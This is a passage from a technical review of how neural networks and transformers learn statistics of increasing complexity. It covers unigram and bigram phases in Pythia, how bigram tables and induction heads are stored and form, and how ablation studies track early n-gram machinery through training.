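Rubruck and colleagues also derived the cause of the early phase in the linear networks. Learning in these networks splits into separate components, and the network learns a component faster the more strongly that component links inputs and outputs across the dataset. A bias acts as an extra input that always equals one, which strengthens the component shared by all examples. Under certain symmetry conditions on the data, Rubruck and colleagues prove that the network learns this shared component first. Linear networks without biases skipped the early phase on the main task, but correlations among the inputs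 could produce it without them, as a nonzero average of h can in a language model. People who learned the same task over three days also showed signs of the early phase. None of the networks was a language model, so the study is mainly evidence that fitting average outputs first is common and does not depend on anything specific to text.

### A bias found in image classifiers

The output-bias argument covers only the fitting of frequencies, so it doesn't explain why a network would learn pairs before triples. To explain that order, researchers turned to a more general idea from work on images. The first-order statistics of a set of images are means, such as the average brightness of each pixel. The second-order statistics are covariances, which measure how two pixels vary together, and higher orders involve three or more pixels. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained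 with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, conjectured that classifiers use statistics of higher and higher order as training continues. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step.

They first worked this out for a single artificial neuron, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through an S-shaped function. The neuron had to separate two classes of points. The first two coordinates of each point lay in one of two rectangles, depending on the point's class, and the other coordinates were noise. A straight line can separate the classes perfectly, but the class means and covariances are not enough to find it.

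Refinetti and colleagues expanded the gradient in powers of the weighted sum. The lowest-order term turns the weights towards the difference between the two class means. The next term corrects this direction for the covariance within each class, which gives the direction used by Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method. A later term is the first to depend on statistics beyond the covariance, and it pushes the weights towards the perfect line. In simulations, the neuron followed the same sequence.

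The neuron's decision boundary was a straight line throughout, so the neuron never learned a more complex kind of function. It learned a better line by using more detailed statistics. This distinguishes the distributional simplicity bias from the older idea that networks learn simple functions first.

Deep networks are too complicated for the same calculation, so Refinetti and colleagues ran experiments on them. They trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They also trained copies with the same starting parameters on three artificial versions of the dataset, then measured every network's accuracy on real photographs. The crudest version preserved only the mean and covariance of each class. For about the first 50 steps, the copy trained on it was as accurate as the network trained on real photographs. The match lasted about 1,000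 steps with images from a generative network and about 2,000 with more realistic images from a diffusion model. Other architectures, including an image transformer, gave similar results.

The evidence is cleanest for the first two orders. Ideally, the next dataset would have matched the real photographs up to third order and had no higher-order structure, but mathematicians have proved that no such distribution exists. The two more realistic datasets approximate the photographs more closely, but they aren't limited to statistics up to a particular order.

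The single-neuron calculation suggests one possible cause of this learning order in deep networks. Any smooth network is approximately linear in its parameters near their starting values. As they move further, a quadratic approximation is needed, and each added degree makes the network sensitive to higher-order statistics. But Refinetti and colleagues point out that this approximation breaks down early in networks that learn their own features, whereas the match with the most realistic images lasted for almost all of training. The order of learning also survived when they started from a network already trained on another image collection, so small random starting weights can't be the whole cause.

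### N-gram frequencies as moments

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) showed in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* that n-gram frequencies are the same kind of quantity as means and covariances, even though tokens have no brightness to average. These quantities are called moments. A moment of order k is the average of a product of k inputs.

The proof starts by turning each token into a one-hot vector, a list with a one in the place for that token and zeros everywhere else. For a sequence of two tokens from the toy corpus, with the vocabulary in the order "the", "dog", "cat", "barks", "sleeps" and the full stop, "the dog" becomes

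(1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0)

The first number in this list, x, is 1 if the first token is "the", and the eighth, y, is 1 if the second token is "dog". Over pairs of adjacent tokens picked at random from the corpus, the average of x is the probability that the first token is "the", or 3/12, and the average of y is the probability that the second is "dog", or 2/12. These first-order moments are unigram frequencies. The product xy is 1 only if both conditions hold, so its average is the frequency of the pair "the dog", which is 2/12. This second-order moment is a bigram frequency.

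Squaring a number x from the first half of the list changes nothing, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. Multiplying x by a different number from the same half always gives zero, because the first token can't be two different words. Any three different numbers from the list include two from the same half, so their product is also always zero, and a sequence of two tokens has no structure beyond second order. In longer sequences, the average of a product of k numbers from different positions is how often k particular tokens occur together at those positions.

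The covariance of x and y is the average of xy minus the product of the two averages:

2/12 − (3/12 × 2/12) = 1/8

The covariance between "the" and "dog" measures how much more often "the dog" occurs than the two word frequencies alone would predict. It also equals the size of the gradient for m("the", "dog") in a model that has already fitted the unigram frequencies, since 3/12 × (2/12 − 2/3) = −1/8. After the unigram stage, covariances therefore drive such a model towards the bigram distribution.

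Belrose and colleagues use "n-gram" more broadly than usual, since the n tokens in their theorem need not be neighbours. For example, "the" followed two places later by "dog", with any token between them, is also a second-order statistic, often called a skip-gram. A bias towards low orders would therefore favour pairs over triples, but it would not explain why adjacent pairs should come before distant ones. The gradient for m(v, w) suggests that adjacent pairs come first because neighbouring tokens in the data usually depend on each other more than distant ones do, so their covariances are larger.

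Belrose and colleagues also offer a reason to expect the bias. They write the loss as a Taylor series around the average input. For a single input number x with mean μ, the average loss is

E[L(x)] = L(μ) + L″(μ)/2 · E[(x − μ)²] + L‴(μ)/6 · E[(x − μ)³] + …

Here E means an average over the data, and the primes mark the second and third derivatives of the loss. The mean enters through the first term, the variance through the second, and so on. With many inputs, there is a term for every combination of them, and the second-order terms contain the covariances. Products of many inputs tend to be small if the inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the term of order n also has a factor of 1/n!, which shrinks very quickly as n grows. The high-order terms should therefore hardly affect the loss of an untrained network. The terms can grow as training changes the derivatives, and Belrose and colleagues argue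 that they will grow in order, starting with the lowest.

This argument motivates the bias but does not prove it. It assumes that the derivatives of an untrained network are well behaved, and Belrose and colleagues give only informal reasons for the crucial claim that the terms grow in order. They write that this "seems natural to suppose", and add that the low-order terms account for far more of the loss at the start, which plausibly makes them the first targets for gradient descent. The expansion also requires a smooth loss, and networks with a common component called ReLU are not smooth, although smooth functions can approximate ReLU as closely as one likes. For text, a further difficulty is that a Taylor series is most reliable near the point of expansion, here the average input, and no token is near that point. In the toy corpus, the average first token would be one quarter "the", one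 sixth "dog" and so on, while every real token is entirely one word. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether networks follow the predicted order.

### Testing Pythia on text with nothing but n-grams

Refinetti and colleagues trained networks on artificial data and tested them on real data. Belrose and colleagues instead trained on real data and tested on artificial data, which let them study ordinary networks at successive points in training. They proposed two criteria for judging whether a network uses statistics only up to a certain order. First, "grafting" the low-order statistics of one class onto examples of another should make the network assign those examples to the class the statistics came from. Second, "deleting" the higher-order statistics should not hurt the network's performance. To delete them, they generated data that matched the low-order statistics of the real data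 and were otherwise as random as possible.

Image networks met both criteria to a considerable degree early in training. When Belrose and colleagues edited CIFAR-10 photographs to have the mean and covariance of another class, one family of networks assigned more than 40% of them to that class at about step 1,000. Chance would be 10%, and a network that still recognised the original object would score below that. On images with only low-order statistics, accuracy peaked early and then fell. The peak was earlier and lower for first-order images than for second-order ones. Photographs of house numbers were an exception, as no network did better than chance on their first-order versions, perhaps because the colours and backgrounds vary so much.

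For language, Belrose and colleagues used only the deletion criterion. They counted unigrams and bigrams in The Pile, the training data of the Pythia models, and used the counts to generate unigram and bigram text in sequences of 2,049 tokens. They also generated 3-gram and 4-gram text from counts in part of The Pile. They then measured the loss on each kind of text at successive checkpoints of Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters.

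The lowest average loss that any predictor could reach is 2.89 bits per byte on the unigram text and 2.04 on the bigram text. (Bits per byte is surprisal divided by the length of the text in bytes, which makes it independent of how long the tokens are.)

On both kinds of text, the models' loss fell steeply to a minimum between steps 64 and 256, within the first 0.2% of training. The minimum came earlier on unigram text than on bigram text, and it was higher. The loss then rose until about step 1,024, even though the models were still improving on ordinary text. One would expect this rise if the models had begun to rely on longer contexts. The word "keys" a few words back helps predict "are" in ordinary text, but in bigram text it adds no information once the preceding word is known, so a model that uses it will make worse predictions.

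On natural text, a network's predictions could correlate with an n-gram model's simply because both predict English well. General skill at predicting English does not explain this result, in which a model does well on bigram text early in training and then gets worse, because bigram text has no English grammar beyond its word pairs.

After about step 1,024, the loss fell again. Belrose and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, the ability to improve predictions by using patterns found earlier in the same text. For instance, after several hundred tokens in random order, a model might stop relying on word order. At six checkpoints, they measured how the largest model's loss changed from the beginning of a sequence to the end. In the early checkpoints, the loss stayed flat along the sequence. On unigram text, it declined somewhat along the sequence by step 1,000 and more after step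 8,000. On bigram text, it declined along the sequence only after step 8,000, well after the overall loss had begun to fall again. Six checkpoints are too few to date the change precisely, and Belrose and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational.

They found no temporary rise in loss on 3-gram or 4-gram text. The loss on 3-gram text leveled off at about the point where the loss on the simpler texts rose, which may be a weaker form of the same effect. Because 4-gram text is more like real text, the benefit of learning about real text may roughly offset the harm from relying on longer contexts. The test gives clear evidence of a unigram phase and a bigram phase, but not of the longer n-gram phases that appear in correlations on natural text.

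In the smaller models, the loss rose again late in training. In the largest models, any late rise on unigram text was too small to distinguish from measurement error. Belrose and colleagues speculate that more sophisticated features eventually displace the early n-gram statistics in smaller models, while larger models have enough capacity to keep both.

Most variations made little difference to the curves. Versions of the same smaller Pythia model with different random starting points behaved almost identically. Belrose and colleagues also retrained the two smallest models with a much longer warm-up, the initial period when the size of each training step gradually increases. This did not consistently change the shape of the curves, so the early phases are probably not a side effect of the usual schedule.

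The study left out skip-grams because counting them would take far too much memory, so it can't show whether networks learn adjacent pairs before distant ones, or whether they learn all kinds of pairs together before any triples.

### How many tokens interact, and how far apart

*A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) groups statistics by how many tokens interact, wherever they are in the sequence, and does not use counts. In a two-token interaction, each visible word separately affects the probability of a hidden word. In a three-token interaction, two visible words together have more effect than the sum of their separate effects.

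They built a simplified transformer to generate text with a limit on these interactions. Its attention weights depend only on the positions of the tokens. With one layer, the score of each candidate for a hidden token is a sum of contributions from single visible tokens, so the model can represent only two-token interactions. The model squares its results between layers. The square of a sum contains products of pairs, so a second layer allows interactions between the hidden token and two visible tokens. Each additional layer doubles the number of visible tokens that can interact, so a model with n layers can represent interactions among at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 tokens, counting the hidden one.

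Rende and colleagues first trained this model on artificial sequences of 20 tokens, generated by a rule that links tokens in groups of four. The loss of a three-layer version fell in steps. It levelled off at the loss of the best two-token approximation, then at that of the best three-token approximation, before reaching that of the true rule. The weights changed in order from the last layer to the first.

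The gradients help explain this order. The last layer connects directly to the input, so it can begin learning two-token interactions even if all the weights are zero. The gradient for the layer below contains the last layer's weights and the lower layer's own output, so it is zero if the weights are zero and small if they are small. This explanation is more specific than the Taylor series of the loss because it identifies which parameters learn slowly and why. But the calculation covers only two layers and treats tokens as single numbers, and Rende and colleagues note that it does not predict how long each stage takes.

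They then trained a four-layer BERT-style model on the TinyStories children's stories. During training, they tested it on text generated by capped models and, for comparison, by a trained BERT-style model without a cap.

| Most tokens that can interact in the test text | When the model's loss on it stopped improving much |
|---|---|
| 3 | about step 10,000 |
| 9 | about step 30,000 |
| 33 | still improving at step 100,000 |
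| no cap | still improving at step 100,000 |

Until about step 6,000, the model's loss was the same on all four texts, even though the loss was already falling quickly. A model that had learned high-order interactions by then should have done better on the texts that contained them. Results were similar on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and for a small autoregressive model, whose loss on the low-order texts levelled off within 500 steps.

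These results extend the evidence for masked models beyond bigrams. But the steps from three tokens to nine and then to 33 are large, and the capped models produce poor text. One sample from the three-token model reads "He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball". Rende and colleagues generated each text by starting from real stories and repeatedly replacing words with the capped model's predictions. They acknowledge that some structure from the real stories may have survived this process, which would blur the differences between the texts.

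The distance between tokens is a separate question from their number. Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, studied distance using artificial sequences that grow like a family tree. A single symbol produces a pair, each of those produces another pair, and after four generations there are 16 symbols. Neighbours that share a parent are directly related, while symbols at opposite ends are related only through the original ancestor. Because the researchers knew the rules, they could calculate the best possible predictions for this data and for altered versions in which relations extend only within blocks of eight, four or two symbols, or in which the symbols are related only through the original ancestor.

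As training progressed, a transformer's predictions matched the calculations that included increasingly long relations. This happened both when the network had to identify the original ancestor and when it had to fill in hidden symbols, as BERT does. The result supports the idea that networks learn short-range structure first. In these trees, however, long-range relations also pass through more generations, so distance itself may not be what makes them harder to learn.

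### Simple, or merely frequent?

In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), Biderman, Khan and colleagues raise another possibility, which they don't test. Networks may simply learn the patterns that occur disproportionately often, and nature, or the way people collect data, may make those patterns easy to describe with low-order statistics. The researchers suggest this could also explain spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones.

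For n-grams, part of the overlap between simplicity and frequency is logically necessary. "Of the first" can't occur more often than "of the", which can't occur more often than "the". Any learner that picked up strings in order of frequency would therefore learn each string no earlier than the shorter strings inside it. Averaged over a whole corpus, its progress would look much like a sequence of unigram, bigram and trigram stages.

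The two readings make different predictions when the strings are unrelated. "Of the" is a longer string than "lollipop", but far more common. If only order mattered, the network should get the frequency of "lollipop" right before it learned that "the" often follows "of". The samples that Chang and colleagues generated at step 1,000 suggest otherwise, because most completions already contained "of the first" even though the networks were then at their most unigram-like. Frequency also predicted over 90% of the variation in when Chang and Bergen's networks learned individual words. The gradient for m(v, w) is proportional to the frequency of v, so frequency should matter in theory too.

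Frequency can't be the whole explanation, because a statistic's order matters even when frequency is the same. The clearest case comes from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, found the distributional simplicity bias in these models too. For about the first 1,000 training steps, a network removed noise from real photographs no better than from random images with the same mean and covariance.

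They then analysed a very small network, with a single vector of weights, on artificial data. The data had two hidden patterns, one visible in the covariance and the other only in fourth-order statistics. Every example contained both patterns, so they were equally frequent. The number of examples needed to find the covariance pattern grew in proportion to d, the number of inputs, while the number needed to find the fourth-order pattern grew at least as fast as d³.

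A network would learn low-order statistics first because its weights start out random. With d inputs, where d is large, a random weight vector is nearly at right angles to any particular pattern, and their overlap is about 1/√d. Gradient descent increases this overlap at a rate proportional to the overlap itself for a covariance pattern, and to its cube for a fourth-order pattern. With 10,000 inputs, the initial overlap is about 0.01 and its cube is 0.000001. The fourth-order signal is therefore about 10,000 times weaker at the start, apart from constant factors, even though the pattern is just as common in the data.

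Bardone and colleagues also prove that this gap is not inevitable. If the two kinds of statistics have correlated hidden causes, learning the covariance helps the network learn the fourth-order pattern, and the number of examples needed for that pattern grows only in proportion to d. Natural text may have this kind of shared structure, since the same grammatical relations produce both common word pairs and longer patterns, but the theorem does not cover text or transformers.

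Frequency and order probably both matter. Frequency affects the strength of the signal in the data, and order affects how slowly a randomly initialized network responds to a signal of a given strength. An experiment could measure their contributions by training language models on artificial text in which a three-token rule applies often and a two-token rule applies rarely. Neither Belrose and colleagues nor Rende and colleagues varied the two factors independently, so we can't tell from their results on text how much of the early n-gram-like behaviour is due to each.

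## Does the network build n-gram machinery early, and what becomes of it?

Early in training, transformers develop parts that store n-gram statistics. Some of these parts stay in use long after the network's predictions have moved away from an n-gram model's, while others disappear or become components of more complicated mechanisms. The evidence is clearest for bigrams in small networks trained on artificial text, because researchers know exactly which statistics that text contains. With ordinary language models, they mostly have to remove a part and see which predictions get worse, and the results can be hard to interpret.

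### Where a transformer can store bigrams

A bigram prediction depends only on the current token, so it doesn't require attention. Most transformers also have feed-forward layers, which process the vector at each position separately. Attention and feed-forward layers both add their output to the vector they receive, and the final vector determines the score of each possible next token. A feed-forward layer can therefore add bigram scores directly.

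Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, show how a single matrix can hold a whole bigram table. Suppose each token v has a random input vector e(v) and a random output vector u(v), all of about length one. If the vectors have many dimensions, any two of them are almost at right angles. The matrix is

W = Σ ln P(w | v) · u(w) e(v)ᵀ, summed over all pairs of tokens v and w

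Each term u(w) e(v)ᵀ turns e(v) into u(w) and turns any vector at right angles to e(v) into zero. In the toy corpus, multiplying W by the input vector of "the" therefore leaves only the terms for words that follow "the". "Dog" gets a score of ln 2/3 and "cat" a score of ln 1/3, and taking exponentials recovers the bigram probabilities. (A pair that never occurs would need a score of minus infinity, so a real network has to make do with a large negative number.)

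Bietti and colleagues then checked whether training produces such a table. They generated text one character at a time from the bigram frequencies of Shakespeare, but changed what followed a few "trigger" characters. Within each 256-character sequence, each trigger always had the same successor, drawn at random for that sequence. A network can learn the ordinary pairs, which they call global bigrams, from the whole dataset, but to predict what follows a trigger, it has to look at what followed that trigger earlier in the sequence.

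Bietti and colleagues trained a simplified two-layer transformer on this text and measured the KL divergence between the global bigram distribution and the predictions of the feed-forward matrix alone. This divergence fell quickly in the first iterations, while the network took longer to learn the pairs specific to each sequence. This is more direct evidence of an internal bigram table than any comparison of the whole network's predictions. But they fixed the token vectors at random values and included only one feed-forward matrix, so the network had few other places to store the table.

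*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) suggests why bigrams end up in a feed-forward layer even though attention layers can also learn them. It calculates the first gradient step for a similar task, in which the token after a trigger is either the correct one for that sequence or, with probability α, a generic token that is the same in every sequence. With N ordinary tokens in the vocabulary, one step raises the generic token's score in proportion to α through the feed-forward layer, but only in proportion to α/N through attention. An untrained attention head averages over the whole sequence, which dilutes the information it passes on about the trigger. Attention also needs on the order of N times as many examples before the signal stands out from the noise.

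They confirmed this division of labour in a trained two-layer model with α set to one half. The full model gave the generic token a probability of about 50%, as it should. When they removed the second feed-forward layer, the model gave the correct token a probability of about 98%. In this model, removing that layer took away the bigram and left the use of context intact.

### Copying from earlier in the text

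The mechanism for predicting token pairs specific to a sequence is called an induction head, although it requires two attention heads in different layers. Suppose that an article mentions "Nadia Verrin" and later contains "Nadia" again, and that each name is one token. If the surname is rare in the training data, a bigram table gives it almost no probability, but the network can still predict it from the earlier mention.

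At the position of "Verrin", a previous-token head in the first layer attends to the token just before it, "Nadia", and copies a transformed version of that token's vector into the vector for "Verrin", which now contains information about both tokens. When the network reaches the second "Nadia", the induction head in the second layer forms a query that matches any position whose vector contains "Nadia" as the preceding token. The head therefore attends to "Verrin", copies it and raises its score as the next token.

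A single attention layer can't do this reliably, because the vector for "Verrin" contains nothing about the preceding token when the layer computes its attention weights. In experiments by Bietti and colleagues, ordinary two-layer transformers correctly predicted over 99% of the characters after repeated triggers when the set of triggers was fixed. A one-layer transformer correctly predicted around 55%.

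In the simplest version of this design, the copied token's score is the sum of its bigram score and a bonus from the induction head. If the bonus is s and the bigram probability is p, the token's odds become

eˢ · p / (1 − p)

With s = 4.6, the odds increase about a hundredfold, so a bigram probability of 1% becomes about 50%, but one of 0.01% becomes only about 1%. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) points out that stored log-probabilities can only lower scores in this design, because the logarithm of a probability is never above zero. The networks that Bietti and colleagues trained were more flexible, and often predicted the copied token when it was unlikely under the global bigrams.

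The parts of the mechanism form in the reverse of the order the network uses them. Bietti and colleagues froze different matrices for the first 300 iterations to see which could learn alone. The matrix that turns a copied token into a score could learn while attention was still spread evenly over the sequence, because the right answer always appears somewhere in the sequence, while other tokens may not. Until that matrix had learned, training the attention weights achieved nothing. After that, the second-layer head learned more easily than the previous-token head. Rende and colleagues found a similar order, from last layer to first, in their simplified transformer.

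In these experiments, the network could form an induction head without first learning global bigrams. Bietti and colleagues ran the freezing experiments with no feed-forward layer and trained the network only on the characters that followed repeated triggers, and the mechanism still reached near-perfect accuracy. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a similar result for a small model that matched items with labels. The model's behaviour depended on 19 numbers, three of which made up the induction head. When the researchers removed the other 16 during training, the induction head formed slightly faster. Bigrams therefore seem to come first because they are quicker to learn. This may not hold in language models, where many mechanisms share the same token vectors.

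Induction heads also form early in language models. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes work by Olsson and colleagues in which induction heads appeared abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and in-context learning improved sharply in the same period. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that these heads appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000 in the Pythia models. Another kind of head, which helps the model infer a task from examples in the prompt, appears at around step 16,000, and the study concludes that this second kind develops from induction heads.

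It is less certain that the two-head mechanism works the same way in large models as in small ones. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tested this by removing the previous-token heads from three pretrained models with about a billion parameters or more and measuring how often each completed an artificial repeated sequence. Pythia 1B's accuracy fell from 4.05% to zero, compared with 4.40% when random heads were removed instead. The drop is expected if the mechanism is at work, but accuracy could fall by only about four percentage points. In OLMoE, another of the three models, removing previous-token heads lowered accuracy from 4.8% to 0.3%, but removing random heads lowered it too, to 1.3%.

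### Extracting a bigram model from Pythia

Ordinary language models have no single matrix that researchers can simply read as a bigram table. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, therefore looked for a small subset of a trained model's parameters that makes bigram predictions when all the others are zero. They kept the parameters fixed and gave each one a multiplier between 0 and 1. They then trained only the multipliers, to minimise

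loss = cross-entropy(bigram distribution, masked model's predictions) + λ · average multiplier

Minimising the cross-entropy is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the bigram distribution. The second term in the loss penalises keeping parameters, so a larger λ gives a smaller subnetwork. The procedure gradually pushed the multipliers towards 0 or 1, so that each parameter was eventually either kept or removed. It did not apply to the token vectors and normalisation parameters, which were always kept.

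In Pythia and GPT-2 models of up to a billion parameters, the match with bigrams stopped improving once the subnetwork had about 10 million parameters, regardless of the full model's size. A subnetwork with 0.17% of Pythia 1B's parameters, not counting token vectors, had surprisals that correlated at 0.959 with those of a bigram model, compared with 0.632 for the whole of Pythia 1B.

The first feed-forward layer held the largest share of the subnetwork at every checkpoint. This fits a more general finding about the first layer. Chang and Bergen fitted linear maps from each layer's vectors to the model's final vectors and measured the typical angle of rotation. In GPT-2 large, the first layer reduced this angle from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees, meaning that much of the change from representing the current token to predicting the next one happened in that layer. The bigram subnetworks also showed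 this drop, while random subsets of the same size and layout showed a much smaller one.

Pythia 1B's subnetworks matched bigram predictions best at about step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's predictions were closest to bigrams. Induction heads appear in the Pythia models at around step 1,000, so the bigram machinery kept improving after the model could copy from context. It then became harder to isolate, with the correlation for a 500,000-parameter subnetwork falling from 0.949 at step 4,000 to 0.919 at the end of training. The subnetwork also spread to other layers, and by the end 17.9% of it was in attention layers. Chang and Bergen suggest that the model may have partly reused these parameters for subtler predictions.

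This evidence has a serious weakness because the search can create a bigram predictor where training has not. With no penalty on size, Chang and Bergen found a subnetwork with a correlation of 0.896 in an untrained Pythia 1B. When they gave the untrained model the trained token vectors, the correlation rose to 0.986, compared with 0.987 in the fully trained model. Given good token vectors, the search can assemble a bigram predictor from hundreds of millions of random parameters. Finding a subnetwork is therefore weak evidence that training built one in the layers. Even the improvement up to step 4,000 could come partly from better token vectors.

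Ablation, which means removing a part or replacing its output with an average, gives better evidence that the subnetwork matters. Removing the bigram subnetwork made the trained models produce incoherent text that repeated a single common token. Removing a random subset of the same size and layout had almost no effect. Chang and Bergen also repeated the search, this time for the small subset that best preserved each model's own predictions. In Pythia 1B, this subset contained 38% of the bigram subnetwork, about 15 times the overlap expected by chance. When the subset had to be very small, its predictions were closer to bigram predictions than to the full model's.

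These results show that the subnetwork is essential to the model, but not that it predicts bigrams in the full model. Removing it made everything fail, as one would expect if all the later layers' computations depended on the first layer's output. Removing a separate bigram component should leave the model's other abilities largely intact, as in the small model of Chen, Bruna and Bietti. Chang and Bergen don't claim that the full model makes hidden bigram predictions, and they note that other parameters might produce the same predictions.

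Chen, Bruna and Bietti found a more selective effect in Pythia 1B when they simplified some of its feed-forward matrices by keeping only the strongest directions in each. Given the prompt "Madrid is located in", the full model gave "the" a probability of 49.9% and "Spain" 7.9%. After the simplification, "the" had 2.7% and "Spain" 30.0%. They also used prompts such as "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Between steps 10 and 1,000, the model always predicted "the", a common word after "to". It began to prefer the name after step 2,000, and at step 14,000 simplification raised the name's advantage over "the" from 2.3 times to 12.3 times.

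This suggests that an early association can remain in the feed-forward layers and compete with an answer from the context. But simplification removes more than bigrams. In Llama 3.1 8B, it raised scores on school mathematics problems from 44.7% to 46.1% when the prompt contained one worked example, but lowered them from 56.0% to 53.8% when the prompt contained eight.

### German trigrams and the neuron they come to depend on

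*Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) found individual neurons in feed-forward layers that respond to a few specific tokens, bigrams or trigrams. Larger models had more of these specialised neurons, and those in each layer mostly responded to strings that earlier layers did not cover. Models therefore handle n-grams in later layers as well as in the first.

Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, followed such neurons through training in a 70-million-parameter model, one of the smallest Pythia models. One of its neurons responds to German text. In the trained model, this neuron directly raises the scores of common German words, much as a table of German unigram frequencies would. It also enables neurons in later layers to recognise and continue common German trigrams, which they do only when the German neuron is active.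 Quirke and colleagues call this combination a contextual n-gram circuit.

To measure this dependence, they set the German neuron's activation to its average on English text and recorded how much the loss increased on 189 German trigrams. Both parts of the circuit developed at around checkpoint 10, when the model learned to predict nearly all the trigrams and the neuron began to distinguish German from English. But the two parts worked independently at first, and disabling the neuron had a negligible effect on the trigrams until around checkpoint 30. The effect then grew for the rest of training, and by the end disabling the neuron more than doubled the trigram loss.

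The gradual connection is puzzling because it brought no matching improvement in the model's predictions. Quirke and colleagues speculate that it reduces interference. A network can represent more strings than it has neurons if the strings share neurons, but unrelated text may then partly activate the response to a German trigram. Making the response also depend on the German signal would prevent some of these false activations. The researchers chose these trigrams because the German neuron strongly affected them, so the result does not show that n-grams in general come to depend on context this way.

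At some point in training, 229 neurons could distinguish German from English well, but most had lost this ability by checkpoint 15. Ablating most of them had little effect on the loss at any stage, so it is unclear why they formed.

The model's ability to predict English and German also improved suddenly around checkpoint 10, which coincided with the warm-up at the start of training. Quirke and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the warm-up caused so many abilities to appear at once. Belrose and colleagues tried a longer warm-up and found that it did not consistently change the n-gram phases, but they did not look at German neurons. The warm-up can't explain the neuron's gradual connection to the trigrams, because most of that connection formed much later.

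### Attention heads that change function

The clearest evidence of reuse comes from a two-layer, attention-only transformer studied in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024). The model learned bigrams in its first 900 steps and longer n-grams between steps 900 and 6,500. Ablating its position vectors raised the loss only from the second period on, which makes sense because bigram predictions don't depend on position. Also in the second period, the heads that would later form the induction mechanism began to exchange information, before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns.

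In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) ablated the heads of this kind of model at step 8,500 and again at the end of training. At step 8,500, some heads that later became previous-token or induction heads were still helping to predict simple multigrams. Multigrams are common sequences of tokens that may have other tokens between them.

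One first-layer head handled different multigrams as training went on. Ablating it at step 8,500 harmed one set of predictions, but by the end of training it mainly harmed the prediction of closing brackets, which a second-layer head specialised in. Wang and colleagues then cut only the connection from the first-layer multigram heads to that second-layer head. By the end of training, this raised the loss on nested brackets but made little difference to simple ones. They conclude that the first-layer heads had lost some simple multigrams and taken on a supporting role.

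A second measurement gave a similar result. Wang and colleagues estimated how much information each head held about text generated by a one-layer model, which can contain only simple patterns. From about the time previous-token heads developed, this information declined relative to what the heads held about ordinary text, especially in the first layer. They can't guarantee that the estimates are accurate, but they have some reason to trust the ranking of the heads. A bigger limitation is that the model they studied had no feed-forward layers. Most language models can store n-grams in those layers while their attention heads do something else, so they may not need to displace simple patterns to make room for complicated ones.

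Some early features lose importance in full transformers too. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) used a single set of features to describe Pythia's activations at several checkpoints. Two of these features detect the word pieces "-ans" and "-ists". Their relative effect on the model's predictions was concentrated in the checkpoints at 1 billion and 4 billion tokens, with only about 15% of it at 286 billion. Detecting a word piece is simpler than predicting an n-gram, so this is only indirect evidence about what happens to n-gram machinery.

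### What ablation can distinguish

In principle, repeating the same ablation at many checkpoints can show whether a part of the network keeps its original function, is reused for another, or loses its function. If it keeps its original function, removing it should harm the same predictions throughout training. If the network reuses it, removing it should begin to harm different predictions, as it did for the first-layer head in the bracket example. If its function fades, removing it should stop harming predictions.

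However, removing a part can also stop mattering because other parts have learned to do the same thing. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) tested heads involved in copying and found that ablating any single head late in training could leave accuracy unchanged at 95%. Destroying the ability required removing one or two heads in small models or at early checkpoints, but three in larger models at late checkpoints. Testing each head separately would have suggested that none of them did copying. A mechanism can also persist while the parts that carry it out change. Biderman and colleagues cite work by Tigges and colleagues in which high-level mechanisms stayed consistent across checkpoints and model sizes.

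Damage from removing components is evidence that they are especially important only if removing others does less harm. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) identified the most important components of OLMo-2-1B for a multiple-choice task at successive checkpoints. At the last two checkpoints, removing the top 30% lowered accuracy from 93–98% to 28–30%, while removing as many random components lowered it to 38–63%. Removing a random 10% did as much damage as removing the top 10%. For the bigram subnetworks, a random comparison showed that the chosen parameters mattered far more than others, but it could not show which of the model's abilities depended on them.

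The studies of German trigrams and bracket heads do not show whether the later circuits needed the earlier n-gram machinery, because they only examined checkpoints from ordinary training runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that ablating a head in a finished model shows only that the model needs it at that checkpoint, not that its formation caused an ability to develop. To test for that dependence, researchers would have to prevent the earlier machinery from forming and continue training. Bietti and colleagues did this for induction heads on artificial text by leaving out the feed-forward layer.

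## How suddenly does syntactic attention appear in masked language models?

In the best-documented case, BERT, syntactic attention appears within about 10,000 steps, between roughly steps 20,000 and 30,000 of training. During this period, some attention heads come to specialise in grammatical relations and the loss drops steeply. Scores on a grammar test start to rise shortly after these heads form. The German trigram circuit in Pythia, by contrast, took most of training to connect. The jump in BERT is probably not an artefact of how researchers measured it, but it may depend on how they trained the model. It is also uncertain how much the model relies on the heads that form during the jump.

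### Scoring attention against grammar

Chen and colleagues measured Syntactic Attention Structure (SAS) with a version of the test that Clark and colleagues had applied to finished models. Let αᵢⱼ be the weight that a head puts on word j when it updates word i. The head's guess at the grammatical parent of word i is the word with the largest weight in either direction:

guess for i = the word j that maximises max(αᵢⱼ, αⱼᵢ)

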